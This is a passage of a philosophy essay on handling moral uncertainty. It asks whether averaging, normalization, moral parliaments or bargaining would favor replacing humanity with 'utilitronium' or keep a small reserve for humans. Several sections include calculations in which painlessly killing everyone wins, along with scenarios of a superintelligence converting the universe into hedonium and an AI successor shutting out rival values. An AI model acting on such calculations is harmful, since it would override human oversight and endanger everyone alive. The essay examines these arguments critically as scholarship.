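Averaging over moral theories tends to favor reducing the risk of extinction, even for people who think the total view is probably false. But the argument depends on the number of future lives, not on their being human. Greaves and Ord do not discuss replacing humanity, which would create far more welfare than human survival would. The same reasoning explains why some ways of handling moral uncertainty could require us to spend everything on super-beneficiaries, as Shulman and Bostrom observed.

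Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The matter humans occupy could support 10^30 good lives, and using it would mean painlessly killing 8 billion people. Let *p* be one's credence in the total view, with the rest in presentism, and let a life count equally on both. Replacement has the higher expected choiceworthiness when

*p* × (10^30 − 8 × 10^9) > (1 − *p*) × 8 × 10^9

This simplifies to *p* > 8 × 10^−21, so replacement wins once credence in the total view passes roughly that threshold. Someone who was 99.9999% sure of presentism would still exceed it by a factor of more than a hundred trillion. If her other theory made killing a person a billion times worse than failing to create one, the threshold would rise only to about 8 × 10^−12.

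A small reserve doesn't help on this scale. Setting aside even 0.01% of the matter would forgo 10^26 lives to save 8 billion.

Presentism could match these stakes only if each living person could come to have as much welfare as 10^20 ordinary lives. Then living people would be super-beneficiaries themselves, and the total view might give no reason to kill them.

Some of the total view's rivals can also support replacement. The average view would do so if the new beings were happier than humans, and variable-value views might well too.

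Critical-level views could protect humans better here than in the cases Greaves and Ord consider. If the most efficient utilitronium were a vast number of tiny minds with a welfare of 5 each, a blended threshold of 10 would count every one of them as a loss. The loss would grow with their number, so it could outweigh the total view's gain. But a designer could avoid this by building fewer, larger minds. If a mind's welfare is the square root of its size, for instance, the best population under that threshold consists of minds with a welfare of 20. The threshold would then affect which minds replace humanity, but it wouldn't give a reason to preserve humanity.

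### Whether this discredits averaging

A method that implies we should end humanity because of such a small credence seems flawed. Greaves and Ord take seriously the possibility that even their own, milder results refute averaging.

They agree that some credences are too small to guide what we do. Nobody should set cats on fire for fun because of a minuscule credence that doing so is extremely good. They also describe Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any reward you name. However little you believe him, some reward would be large enough to make handing over the wallet the better choice on average. That seems absurd for reasons that have nothing to do with morality, so the problem may be how averaging handles extremely small probabilities of extremely large stakes. Averaging gives good advice in less extreme cases,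 such as insuring a house against a fire that will almost certainly never happen.

Greaves and Ord think extinction risk and space settlement are more like insurance, for two reasons. First, an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total view and its critical-level relatives, given how badly every alternative fares in population ethics. Second, the recommendations are not repugnant, since most people already think extinction would be very bad and have little objection to settling space.

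Only the first of these reasons applies to replacement. Killing everyone is about as repugnant as a recommendation can be. But a fix that affects only minuscule credences would not block it, because a credence of 1% is more than a billion billion times the threshold in the illustration.

Avoiding the conclusion therefore requires either rejecting averaging more broadly or changing the scale. Greaves and Ord say that rejecting averaging because of results like theirs "does not seem unreasonable", though it raises the question of what to use instead. Excluding theories with infinite stakes would not be enough, since the total view wins even when the stakes are finite. Replacement seems to me a stronger reason to reject averaging than the cases they had in mind, at least on a scale where lives count equally.

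### Giving each theory an equal say

Normalization rescales each theory so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Suppose the rival to the total view is one on which human survival matters most, such as Frick's, labeled "the human side" here. There are three options: give everything to utilitronium, give everything to humans, or keep a 0.01% reserve for humans, as Shulman and Bostrom consider. The reserve scores 0.9999 on the total view. Assume it scores 0.9 on the human side, because humanity would survive and flourish but give up the rest of the universe. The last three columns show expected choiceworthiness at three levels of credence in the total view.

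| Option | Total view | Human side | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to utilitronium | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99990 |
| 0.01% human reserve | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.94995 | 0.9989 | 0.99989 |
| Everything to humans | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The reserve beats giving everything to utilitronium when 0.9 × (1 − *p*) > 0.0001 × *p*, which holds until *p* reaches about 99.99%. It also beats giving everything to humans once *p* is above about 9%. The enormous change from the previous illustration comes entirely from the scale.

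Even if the reserve scored only 0.1 on the human side instead of 0.9, it would still win until credence in the total view reached 99.9%. The reserve does this well because humans can get much of what they need from a small share of resources. If their score rose in proportion to their resources, the reserve would score 0.0001 on the human side, and it would lose to utilitronium once credence in the total view passed one half.

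Equalizing the gap between best and worst is the simplest way to normalize, but it can give some theories far too much influence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman with 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values range only from saving 10 billion lives to condemning 10 billion people to lives of agony. Her other 1% is in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories' ranges must match across all possible choices, the lie is as bad on the second theory as those 10 billion lives of agony are on the first. She would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the ban were 0.000001%.

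The ban gets this influence by putting nearly every option at one extreme or the other. MacAskill and colleagues therefore instead equalize variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. They divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A theory with most of its scores at the extremes has a large standard deviation, so its scores shrink more.

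One argument for scaling moral theories to have equal variance is that this gives them equal influence. A theory that scores every option the same can never affect a decision, and the standard deviation measures how far a theory is from that. A second argument is that theories should have equal voting power. If we don't yet know how credence will be divided among them, a slight increase in credence in any theory should improve the expected decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory. Only equal variance ensures this.

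In the reserve example, the two methods give nearly the same result. If the three options carry equal weight, the standard deviations are about 0.47 for the total view and 0.45 for the human side, and the reserve remains the best option until credence in the total view reaches about 99.99%.

One objection to normalizing is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose we add a fourth option, torturing everyone alive, that is a hundred times as far below replacement on the human side as giving everything to humans is above it. With the best and worst options again fixed at 1 and 0, the difference between replacement and the reserve shrinks to less than a hundredth of the human side's scale. The reserve now loses to utilitronium once credence in the total view passes 98.9%, even though the option of torturing people seems irrelevant to whether we should replace them.

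One could instead normalize over all conceivable options, so that making another option available wouldn't change the normalization. But it is hard to know how a theory's scores are spread over all conceivable options, and the total view's range would be infinite because it has no best conceivable outcome. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options, and accept that irrelevant options can sometimes affect the choice.

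The more serious objection is that normalization discards information about stakes. Suppose one form of utilitarianism counts only humans and another counts all sentient creatures, with an animal's life worth half a human's. In a world with 100 humans and 800 animals, the total value is 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. Scaling both totals to 100 would make the humans together worth 100 on the first theory but only 20 on the second, although the two theories agree on the value of each human life.

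Normalization also distorts how the stakes change when someone changes their mind about what matters. MacAskill and colleagues describe a man, Meursault, who stops believing in the value of art, then in any reason to help others, and finally in the value of his own happiness. He would naturally think that less was at stake after each step. If we normalize, the total at stake stays constant until he gives up his last value, when it drops to nothing.

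For these reasons they normalize only theories that have no common measure. They treat the total view and presentism as a clear case of theories that do have one, since both assign the same value to benefits for living people. Someone whose only doubt about the total view is whether future people count therefore can't use normalization to avoid the threshold of 8 in 10^21. Someone who doubts it because of Frick's final value or Williams's loyalty to humanity has a better case for normalizing, because it is much less clear how many happy lives those considerations are worth. If she also had some credence in presentism, she would keep it on the same scale as the total view and normalize that scale as a whole against the others.

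### Infinite stakes on the human side

Fanaticism, where a theory with a tiny credence determines the choice because its stakes are so high, can also favor humans. Suppose a theory holds that no benefit could justify killing an innocent person. A natural way to represent this is to give killing a choiceworthiness of minus infinity. Any credence above zero in that theory then makes the expected choiceworthiness of killing minus infinity too. Painless killing would therefore rank below not killing, however many lives it made possible, even if credence in the total view were close to 1.

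That would give living people real protection, but it goes too far, because the same tiny credence would forbid killing one person to save the rest of humanity. Like the right not to be killed, the ban would also still allow a last generation.

Another problem is that infinities can appear on both sides. If it is possible that killing is infinitely wrong, it is presumably also possible, however unlikely, that refusing to create a blissful civilization is infinitely wrong. The average is then undefined, because it includes both plus and minus infinity. MacAskill and colleagues think this would happen with every choice we face, so the method could never recommend anything.

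The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested either accepting the counterintuitive verdicts or giving fanatical theories at most an infinitesimal credence. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. The first doesn't help if there are no verdicts to accept. The second looks overconfident, because Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, at least on some readings, defended absolute bans. Their main reply is that infinite stakes cause just as much trouble when we are uncertain about facts. Someone with a small credence in an eternal heaven for churchgoers faces the same problem, and whatever solves it there should also solve it for morality. This is a fair defense of averaging against other methods, but it leaves the problem unsolved.

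They also suggest that an absolute ban might only rank options, without implying anything about *how much* worse killing is than anything else. Or one could match the theories differently. The infinity arises because we assume that a life saved or created has the same value on both theories. If we assume instead that a *killing* is equally bad on both, it is only finitely bad, and on the absolutist theory the value of creating lives only breaks ties. Someone unsure which match is right should give each some credence. But then the total view would again determine her choice, since 10^30 lives would outweigh 8 billion killings unless her credence in the second match were extraordinarily small.

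### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

All of this assumes that uncertainty about morality affects what we ought to do. The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny this. On their view, you ought to do whatever the true moral theory requires, even if you can't know which theory that is. So if the total view and the duty to maximize are correct, we ought to replace humanity when we can, and otherwise we ought not to. Our doubts give us no reason to hedge in either case, and postponing the decision to learn more would be equally hard to justify.

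MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Susan and her two patients. In one sense she ought not to split the medicine, because both theories she considers imply that splitting is wrong. But there is clearly another sense in which she ought to split it, and a theory of moral uncertainty is about that sense. They also imagine that she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought hard about chimpanzees. Paying would be sensible, even though on either theory it is worse than simply giving the medicine to the right patient.

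Weatherson objects that hedging is a kind of fetishism. He thinks a good person cares about people in need and about keeping her promises, and has no separate interest in doing what is right as such. The reply is that a good person can care about both. If she discovers that she has been acting wrongly, the discovery should move her and change what else she cares about. Weatherson also allows that someone may avoid an act because it might be cowardly, so he already accepts that moral risks can count.

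Another worry is regress. If we need a rule for doubts about morality, we may need a second rule for doubts about the first, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues answer that no person is uncertain at every level. At some point we stop having doubts, if only because we can no longer follow the question, and we can act on the rule at that level.

Harman argues that sincerely believing a terrible act is right does not excuse a person from blame, because the belief itself shows that they don't care enough about what makes the act wrong. Hitler would be no less to blame if he had been certain that the Holocaust was justified. The reply is that Susan has examined the evidence as well as she can and is trying to avoid a grave wrong, which is different from acting on blind conviction. This seems right about Susan, but Harman's point would apply fully to somebody who killed eight billion people because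 a calculation favored it, and the honesty of the calculation might not excuse them at all.

Weatherson also distrusts any argument that would have us act as if a view were true as soon as we admit a non-zero chance that it is, and these replies don't remove that worry. MacAskill and colleagues share his distrust, but usually blame careless application. For instance, when people argue from a small credence in Peter Singer's view that we must give most of our money to the poor, they tend to forget that on other theories the sacrifice is a real loss. This explanation fits replacement less well, because the calculation above includes the deaths of everyone alive and the total view still wins at a credence of one in a billion.

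## How a moral parliament would decide whether to keep humanity

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, suggested handling moral uncertainty with an imaginary parliament. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do whatever they decide. A theory gets no extra delegates for attaching enormous value to the outcome it favors, though that value could decide the result if you averaged over theories on a common scale.

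Bostrom gives the example of someone with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in moral egoism, the view that one should pursue only one's own interests. The egoist delegates would win most votes. But the utilitarians care about some issues far more than others, so they could support the egoists on minor matters in return for concessions on major ones. This person might give part of their income to existential risk research and otherwise live completely selfishly.

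Bostrom developed the model with Toby Ord and called it "a kind of metaphor", which they did not think was literally and exactly correct. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 LessWrong discussion, reproduces a comment in which Bostrom added that they had no rule for setting the agenda and no full account of which bargaining tactics to allow. Whether the parliament would keep humanity depends on how one fills these gaps.

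### Majority rule and the imaginary lottery

Suppose a parliament has 100 delegates. Sixty represent the total view, and 40 represent the human side, the view in the last section's example that human survival matters most. Under plain majority rule, 51 delegates are enough to win any vote. The 60 therefore have no reason to bargain, and they end humanity by turning everything into utilitronium.

Bostrom and Ord avoid this by having the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The 60 delegates then think they have a 40% chance of losing everything, so they have a strong reason to offer the other side something. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so an option that almost everyone dislikes cannot win by luck.

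Newberry and Ord (2021) work this out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They call the imagined lottery "proportional chances voting". Before the vote, delegates can trade support on one motion for support on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She has a credence of 0.4 that only human welfare matters, 0.3 that pigs count but clams don't, 0.1 that all animals count, and 0.2 that eating pork is always forbidden. She would enjoy the pie most, and her most probable theory recommends it. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. But 60 of the 100 delegates in her moral parliament strongly object to the pie, 10 strongly object to the linguine, and none strongly object to the curry. Each vote for the pie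 seems to give it some chance of being chosen, so its opponents have a reason to bargain, and Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry. A human reserve has a similar appeal, since hardly any theory ranks it first but several would count it as acceptable.

The parliament also resists fanaticism, because a theory's power depends only on its number of delegates. A credence of one in a billion in the total view, which was more than enough to justify ending humanity in the last section's illustration, would give that view only one vote in a billion here.

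Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can also find compromises that averaging would miss, but this requires a different voting rule or delegates who dislike risk. Suppose each of two options scores 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, while a compromise scores 0.45 on both. Averaging never selects the compromise, whatever the credences, because one of the extremes always averages at least 0.5. Delegates who believe in the lottery would also reject it if the two sides had equal numbers, since each side would expect 0.5 from the lottery. This limitation makes little difference to the 0.01% reserve, which scored at least 0.9 on both sides.

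A participant in the LessWrong discussion noticed a problem with deceiving the delegates. If delegates think every vote adds to an option's chances, they have no reason to unite behind one option. Imagine that 30 delegates vote for utilitronium, 25 for giving everything to humans, 24 for a large reserve and 21 for postponing the decision. Utilitronium wins, even though the other 70 delegates want humanity to continue. Another participant suggested approval voting, which lets delegates support as many options as they like and would probably solve this problem.

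A moral parliament's preferences can run in a circle, which Newberry and Ord consider a major theoretical defect. Suppose three views each hold a third of the seats. The total view ranks the options by total welfare. A "coexistence" view wants humans to survive alongside as many other happy beings as possible. A "no zoos" view holds that humans should control their own future, and that living on a reserve would be so degrading that extinction would be better.

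| | Total view | Coexistence | No zoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Utilitronium | Reserve | Everything to humans |
| Second | Reserve | Everything to humans | Utilitronium |
| Worst | Everything to humans | Utilitronium | Reserve |

In pairwise votes, utilitronium beats the reserve, the reserve beats giving everything to humans, and giving everything to humans beats utilitronium, each by two to one. So if only two options are available, what happens to humanity depends on which two they are, and whoever sets the agenda can decide the outcome.

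Newberry and Ord think some defect of this kind is almost unavoidable in a method that avoids fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's result that any method for handling uncertainty about facts must either let tiny chances of enormous gains dominate, reject even huge gains to avoid slightly worse odds, or produce preferences that don't form a consistent order. Someone who finds fanaticism about replacement intolerable may think inconsistent preferences are the least bad of the three.

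### When the delegates would accept a reserve

Let *p* be the credence in the total view, and give the remaining 1 − *p* to the human side. If the delegates can't agree, they expect a lottery, called the disagreement point, that gives everything to utilitronium with probability *p* and to humans with probability 1 − *p*. If each side's best outcome scores 1 and its worst scores 0, the lottery is worth *p* to the total view's delegates and 1 − *p* to the human side's.

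A reserve with a share *s* of all resources leaves 1 − *s* for utilitronium. The total view's delegates gain from accepting it only if 1 − *s* is greater than *p*, or in other words if

*s* < 1 − *p*

The human side's delegates gain only if the reserve is worth more than 1 − *p* to them.

At *p* = 0.9, a reserve of 0.01% (*s* = 0.0001) easily meets both conditions. The total view's delegates get 0.9999 instead of the 0.9 they expect from the lottery. The human side's delegates get 0.9 instead of 0.1, if we keep the earlier assumption about how much the reserve is worth to them. But at *p* = 0.99999, the total view's delegates would refuse the same reserve, because giving up 0.01% for certain is worse for them than a 0.001% risk of losing everything.

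They would still consider a reserve smaller than 0.001%. The human side would accept one if it were worth more than 0.00001 to them, which is a very low bar. Whether some deal is possible therefore depends on how quickly the human side's score falls as the reserve shrinks:

- If the score is proportional to the share, no deal is possible at any credence, because *s* would have to be both above and below 1 − *p*.
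- If humans need some minimum share *m* to survive at all, and a smaller one is worthless to them, deals become impossible once *p* reaches 1 − *m*.
- If even the tiniest reserve is worth disproportionately much, a deal is possible at every credence short of 1.

When bargaining fails, the delegates' false belief that a lottery decides the vote can be disastrous for humans. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and the human side's score is proportional to its resources. Its delegates would turn down a guaranteed 39% of the universe, because they think they have a 40% chance of getting all of it. They then lose the vote 60 to 40, and humanity ends. If they had known that the majority always wins, they would have accepted almost any offer.

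### The Nash bargaining solution

Reserves of many different sizes would often satisfy both sides. Suppose a reserve *s* scores 90,000*s*/(1 + 90,000*s*) for the human side. This invented formula gives 0.9 for a reserve of 0.01%, as before, and approaches 1 for much larger reserves. At *p* = 0.9, the human side would accept anything above about 0.0001% of the universe, and the total view's delegates would accept anything below 10%. The top of that range is about 80,000 times the bottom.

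The usual way to choose within such a range is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Gains of 4 and 4, for example, have a product of 16 and beat gains of 2 and 6, which have a product of 12. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the rule to moral theories and leave out voting altogether. They raise each gain to the power of the credence in that theory, so the rule chooses the option *x* that maximizes

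(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

Here *u*₁(*x*) is the option's score on the first theory, *d*₁ is that theory's score for the disagreement point, and *p*₁ is the credence in it. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a trillion multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so it never changes which option wins. The rule therefore doesn't require comparing scores across theories, and the 10^30 lives that determined the result under averaging give the total view no extra power.

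The disagreement point is harder to settle. If wage talks break down, a particular outcome follows, such as a strike. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no such outcome for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the credence lottery, a hypothetical point at which each theory gets its worst available score, and an independently fixed option, such as doing nothing. They find none of these uniquely compelling.

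The table shows the reserve that the Nash rule would select under the formula above, with the human side's score in brackets.

| Disagreement point | Weight on each gain | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence lottery | Equal | 0.11% (0.99) | 0.0004% (0.27) |
| Credence lottery | By credence | 0.036% (0.97) | 0.00000002% (0.00002) |
| Each theory's worst score | By credence | 0.11% (0.99) | 0.0006% (0.36) |

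At 90% credence in the total view, every version gives humans more than 0.01%, because the total view's delegates give up very little by conceding that much and the product rises quickly as the human side gains. At 99.999% credence, the versions give different results. With both the lottery and the credence weights, humans get a deal worth about as much to them as a 1 in 50,000 chance of having everything.

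That version arguably counts the credences twice. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that theories should have equal power when bargaining starts from the credence lottery, which already favors the more probable theory, and unequal power when it starts from a neutral point. Another also preferred equal weights at first, but then noted that a product over all the delegates, rather than all the theories, automatically includes the credence weights.

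Equal weights also have the problem that the result depends on how we count theories. If we divided the total view into ten variants that agree on everything relevant here, it would contribute ten factors to the product instead of one, and the reserve at *p* = 0.9 would shrink from 0.11% to about 0.035%. With credence weights, dividing the view this way makes no difference.

Starting from "doing nothing" would protect humans far better than any version in the table. If life on Earth simply goes on when talks fail, the human side's delegates, however few, can reject every proposal that ends humanity. But the delegates of any other theory that favors the status quo would have the same veto. Someone with a one-in-a-billion credence that changing nature is a grave wrong could never agree to eradicate a disease. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that the Nash rule can be fanatical in this way.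 It can favor a theory held with 1% credence if a breakdown in talks would be far worse by the standards of the theory held with the other 99%.

### How much bargaining adds to averaging

With only two options, nothing improves on the credence lottery for both theories, so the Nash rule recommends that lottery. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, imagines someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. The rule recommends eating meat with a probability of 90%, however serious the possible wrong. Similarly, if we could only replace humanity or leave it everything, the rule would recommend a 90% chance of replacing it at *p* = 0.9.

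When a compromise is available, the Nash rule behaves much like averaging normalized scores. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, one option scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.7 on both. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, the Nash rule selects the compromise whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. Averaging selects it over the same range, because the compromise always averages 0.7 while the other two options average *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the credence in the first theory.

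Outside that range, averaging switches to an extreme, while the Nash rule holds a lottery between the extreme and the compromise. For the 0.01% reserve, both methods stop choosing the compromise outright when credence in the total view reaches about 99.99%. At 99.999%, averaging gives everything to utilitronium. If no smaller reserve is possible, the Nash rule gives humans a 10% chance of getting the 0.01% reserve.

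Maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing the average of the logarithms of the gains, weighted by credence. A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so the rule avoids leaving any theory with no gain. This provides less protection against ending humanity than it seems to, because the gains are already averages over what might happen, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out. If the human side's score were proportional to its resources, the rule would be indifferent between giving humans a tenth of the universe and giving them a 10% chance of all of it. Most people who want to hedge would much prefer the guaranteed tenth.

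Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of averaging, partly for this reason and partly because its answer can depend on whether several decisions are negotiated together. In the published paper (2024), they leave open which is better. They find that bargaining does many of the things people hoped a parliament would do, but that normalized averaging does them too.

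This seems right about the reserve. Both methods favor it at credences well above 90%, because neither lets the total view's enormous numbers count for more than its share. Bargaining has an advantage for someone who both thinks the total view and its rivals have no common scale and doubts that normalization is a reasonable substitute.

### Dividing the universe instead of the chances

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a market-like version of bargaining. They start from the intuition that someone torn between two charities should split her donations according to her credences, as some large philanthropic funders roughly do. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, had explored giving each theory a share of one's resources in proportion to one's credence in it. In the newer paper, each theory's representative owns such a share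 and can spend it or trade with the others. The disagreement point is the outcome if each representative spends its own share without trading.

Trade matters when the representatives would otherwise work against each other. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, on which it is gravely wrong to create people. Left to themselves, one representative would fund a fertility charity and the other a contraception charity, and the effects would cancel out. Both think that malaria nets do some good. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the Nash rule maximizes

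(10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*) × (−10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*)

The maximum is at *m* = 1, so everything goes to the nets.

Applied to the universe, this approach is generous to humans. With 90% credence in the total view, the human side starts with a tenth of all resources. If it cares only about the size of its share, it has no reason to trade any of it away. Under the lottery, 1 − *p* was a ceiling that any reserve had to stay below, but here it is what humans own before bargaining begins. Even at *p* = 0.99999 they would have 0.001% of the universe, which scores 0.47 on the formula above. (If their score were simply proportional to their share, they would still get 1 − *p* for certain, where the lottery version led to no deal and a lost vote.)

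Some decisions can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case in which you could push a man named George in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. You have a credence of 10% that you should push him and 90% that doing so would violate his rights, and pushing him part of the way is no compromise. They suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding that matches your credence in the view they represent, and letting the representatives make contracts before the draw. In this case, no contract would help both sides. You could then run the lottery or choose the option most likely to win. One of the authors finds running the lottery intuitively plausible, while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

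If killing everyone is a decision like pushing George, humans have no share to keep. At *p* = 0.9, replacement would have a 90% chance of going ahead if we ran the lottery, and would be certain if we took the likelier option. If the decision is instead about how to use the universe's matter, humans keep a tenth. Dividing the matter seems more natural, since most of it is lifeless and far away. But the representatives in this model control only what the decision-maker owns, and no decision-maker owns the eight billion people whose bodies are part of that matter. A utilitarian representative therefore couldn't use those people's bodies, just as Jane's couldn't donate her neighbor's savings.

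### Who gets a seat

So far the human side has been a single party. In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks considered a more varied parliament as a possible objective for a powerful AI. Its simulated delegates are 40% utilitarian, 30% Kantian and 30% virtue ethicist, meaning they think morality is mainly about good character. He says the utilitarians might want to replace us, which the Kantians would adamantly oppose. But the Kantians in this example care only that nobody kills us, not how well we live, so the two groups might agree that the AI should keep humans and maximize their well-being. Hendrycks warns that a parliament doesn't guarantee that AIs would be good for us, though he thinks it would probably make catastrophe less likely.

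The deal is less attractive to the utilitarians than it sounds, because on the total view they would still be giving up a planet's worth of utilitronium. With 40% of the seats, their expected value from the lottery is 0.4, and they would want most of the remaining universe before agreeing to leave humans alone. The Kantians could grant them that share without giving up anything they care about.

Delegates for the total view and presentism could also agree to a last generation, which kills nobody. In a parliament with 40 delegates for the total view, 30 for presentism and 30 for Frick's view, that would give 70 votes to an arrangement that ends humanity. Only Frick's delegates would still need persuading, and only because they are imagined to have a 30% chance of winning.

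Delegates for humanity may have little to bargain with if a small reserve would satisfy them. Suppose the human side consists entirely of such delegates, with 10% of the seats, and that if they won they would take 0.01% of the universe and leave the rest for utilitronium. The total view's delegates then expect to give up only 0.001% on average, so they would refuse any larger reserve. If humans need the full 0.01%, utilitronium wins by 90 votes to 10. If the human delegates would instead have taken the whole universe, they would get their reserve, because the total view's delegates would have much more to lose.

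Frick's delegates might also be indifferent between giving humanity a small reserve and giving it everything, as long as humanity lasts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the credence lottery isn't well defined when several options tie for best under a theory. Humanity's fate could then depend on which of the tied options these delegates would have picked, and their theory doesn't determine that choice.

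Giving a seat to the view that nothing matters creates a stranger problem. Greaves points out that the Nash rule gives almost no guidance once we have any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. Such a theory can never gain from a deal, so its factor in the product is always zero. That makes every option's product zero, and the rule ranks them all equally. Excluding the theory seems harmless because its delegates wouldn't mind, but then a positive credence is not enough for a seat.

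Seats could also go to people instead of theories. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, says that AI systems could simulate a parliament of important moral views "or stakeholders". Humans would then have delegates because the decision affects them, even if nobody believed a theory that required their survival. But digital minds would presumably be stakeholders too, and they could soon far outnumber humans.

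### Whether delegates may threaten each other

Real negotiators sometimes improve their position by threatening to do something they would not otherwise want to do. If moral delegates could do this, the total view's delegates could threaten to torture everyone before replacing them if talks fail and they win the lottery. Carrying out the threat would be only slightly worse by their own standard, because the torture of eight billion people would barely reduce a total that includes 10^30 good lives. Suppose that, for the human side, giving humans everything scores 1, painless replacement scores 0, and torture followed by replacement scores −1. At *p* = 0.9, the disagreement point is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 to the human side, so its delegates would agree to painless replacement.

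The human side's delegates could also threaten to fill the universe with suffering if they won. If that scored −1 on the total view, the lottery would be worth only 0.8 to the other side, which would then accept a reserve of up to 20% instead of 10%. But most theories that value humanity would condemn carrying out this threat, so it would be hard to believe.

Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates don't blackmail each other, but he hadn't fully specified what that rules out. One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed replacing the negotiators with a fixed procedure for accepting deals. Another suggestion there was to use the lottery over each theory's honest favorite as the disagreement point. Delegates then can't choose what happens if talks fail, so threats of the kind above have no effect. A delegate could still lie about its favorite, and Newberry and Ord note that most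 voting systems reward some misrepresentation of this kind. They reply that, because the parliament is imaginary, we can stipulate that delegates are honest. That is fair, but it also stops Frick's modest delegates from using the one bluff that might have saved them, pretending to want the whole universe.

Delegates could also try to get rid of each other. Participants in two Boston workshops considered an AI that combines several value systems through something like a vote and is about to build a more powerful successor. If a majority of the systems proposes a successor that represents only themselves, each of them gains by voting for it. The participants looked for a voting system that reliably prevents this and didn't find one. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied that delegates who believe in the lottery would have a reason to agree in advance never to support such proposals,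 since any of them might be the one shut out. But the commenter thought some would refuse to agree if they expected a chance to shut out their opponents first.

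## Reserving a small share of the cosmos for humans

Averaging normalized scores and bargaining often lead to the same deal, in which nearly everything becomes utilitronium and humans keep a little. The deal seems to require little sacrifice because additional resources matter more for utilitronium than for humans once humans have a small share. On the total view, the hundred-billionth galaxy of utilitronium is worth as much as the first. For humans, one planet keeps the species alive and a few more make it safer, but it is hard to say what people would do with a millionth galaxy that they couldn't do with the first.

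*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organization Forethought, discusses the same pattern in how individuals spend. Its authors write a person's utility as

U = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)

where *x* is what she spends on her own interests and *y* is what she spends on doing good. If *f* levels off while *g* keeps rising in a straight line, a rich enough person will spend nearly all of any further wealth on doing good, even if she cares about it only slightly. But self-interest doesn't always level off. Someone might want to live for as long as possible, or to collect star systems as other people collect stamps. And if many people each want to be the richest, their combined demand has no limit.

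The paper also describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy, live in peace and freedom on a restored Earth or beyond it. Its authors intuitively think that no better future would justify giving up this utopia for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. If they are right, humans could have most of what matters to them without using even one galaxy.

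### Proposals for a reserve

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling a superintelligent AI to work out what is morally right and then do it. If it concluded that we ought to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, it might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible, and we would all probably die. Bostrom suggests setting aside a small preserve for us, such as the Milky Way. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, while humans and animals could thrive in the preserve for billions of years and perhaps develop into "beatific posthuman spirits".

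In Bostrom's story, humans keep the Milky Way because we would like to survive even if morality requires otherwise. The AI has already settled the moral question, so this isn't strictly a hedge against moral uncertainty. Bostrom admits that anyone who prefers this option does not put morality first unconditionally, but he thinks they can still give morality great weight. Someone who doubts utilitarianism could defend the same division as a hedge.

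Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- **Policy A** gives all resources to humans.
- **Policy B** gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- **Policy C** gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

By total utilitarian standards, giving digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests that, from an ordinary human perspective, this split may also be at least 90% as desirable as giving humans everything. The 90% figure is a rough guess, and it assumes digital minds would make the world so rich that 0.01% of its wealth would be far more than humans have today.

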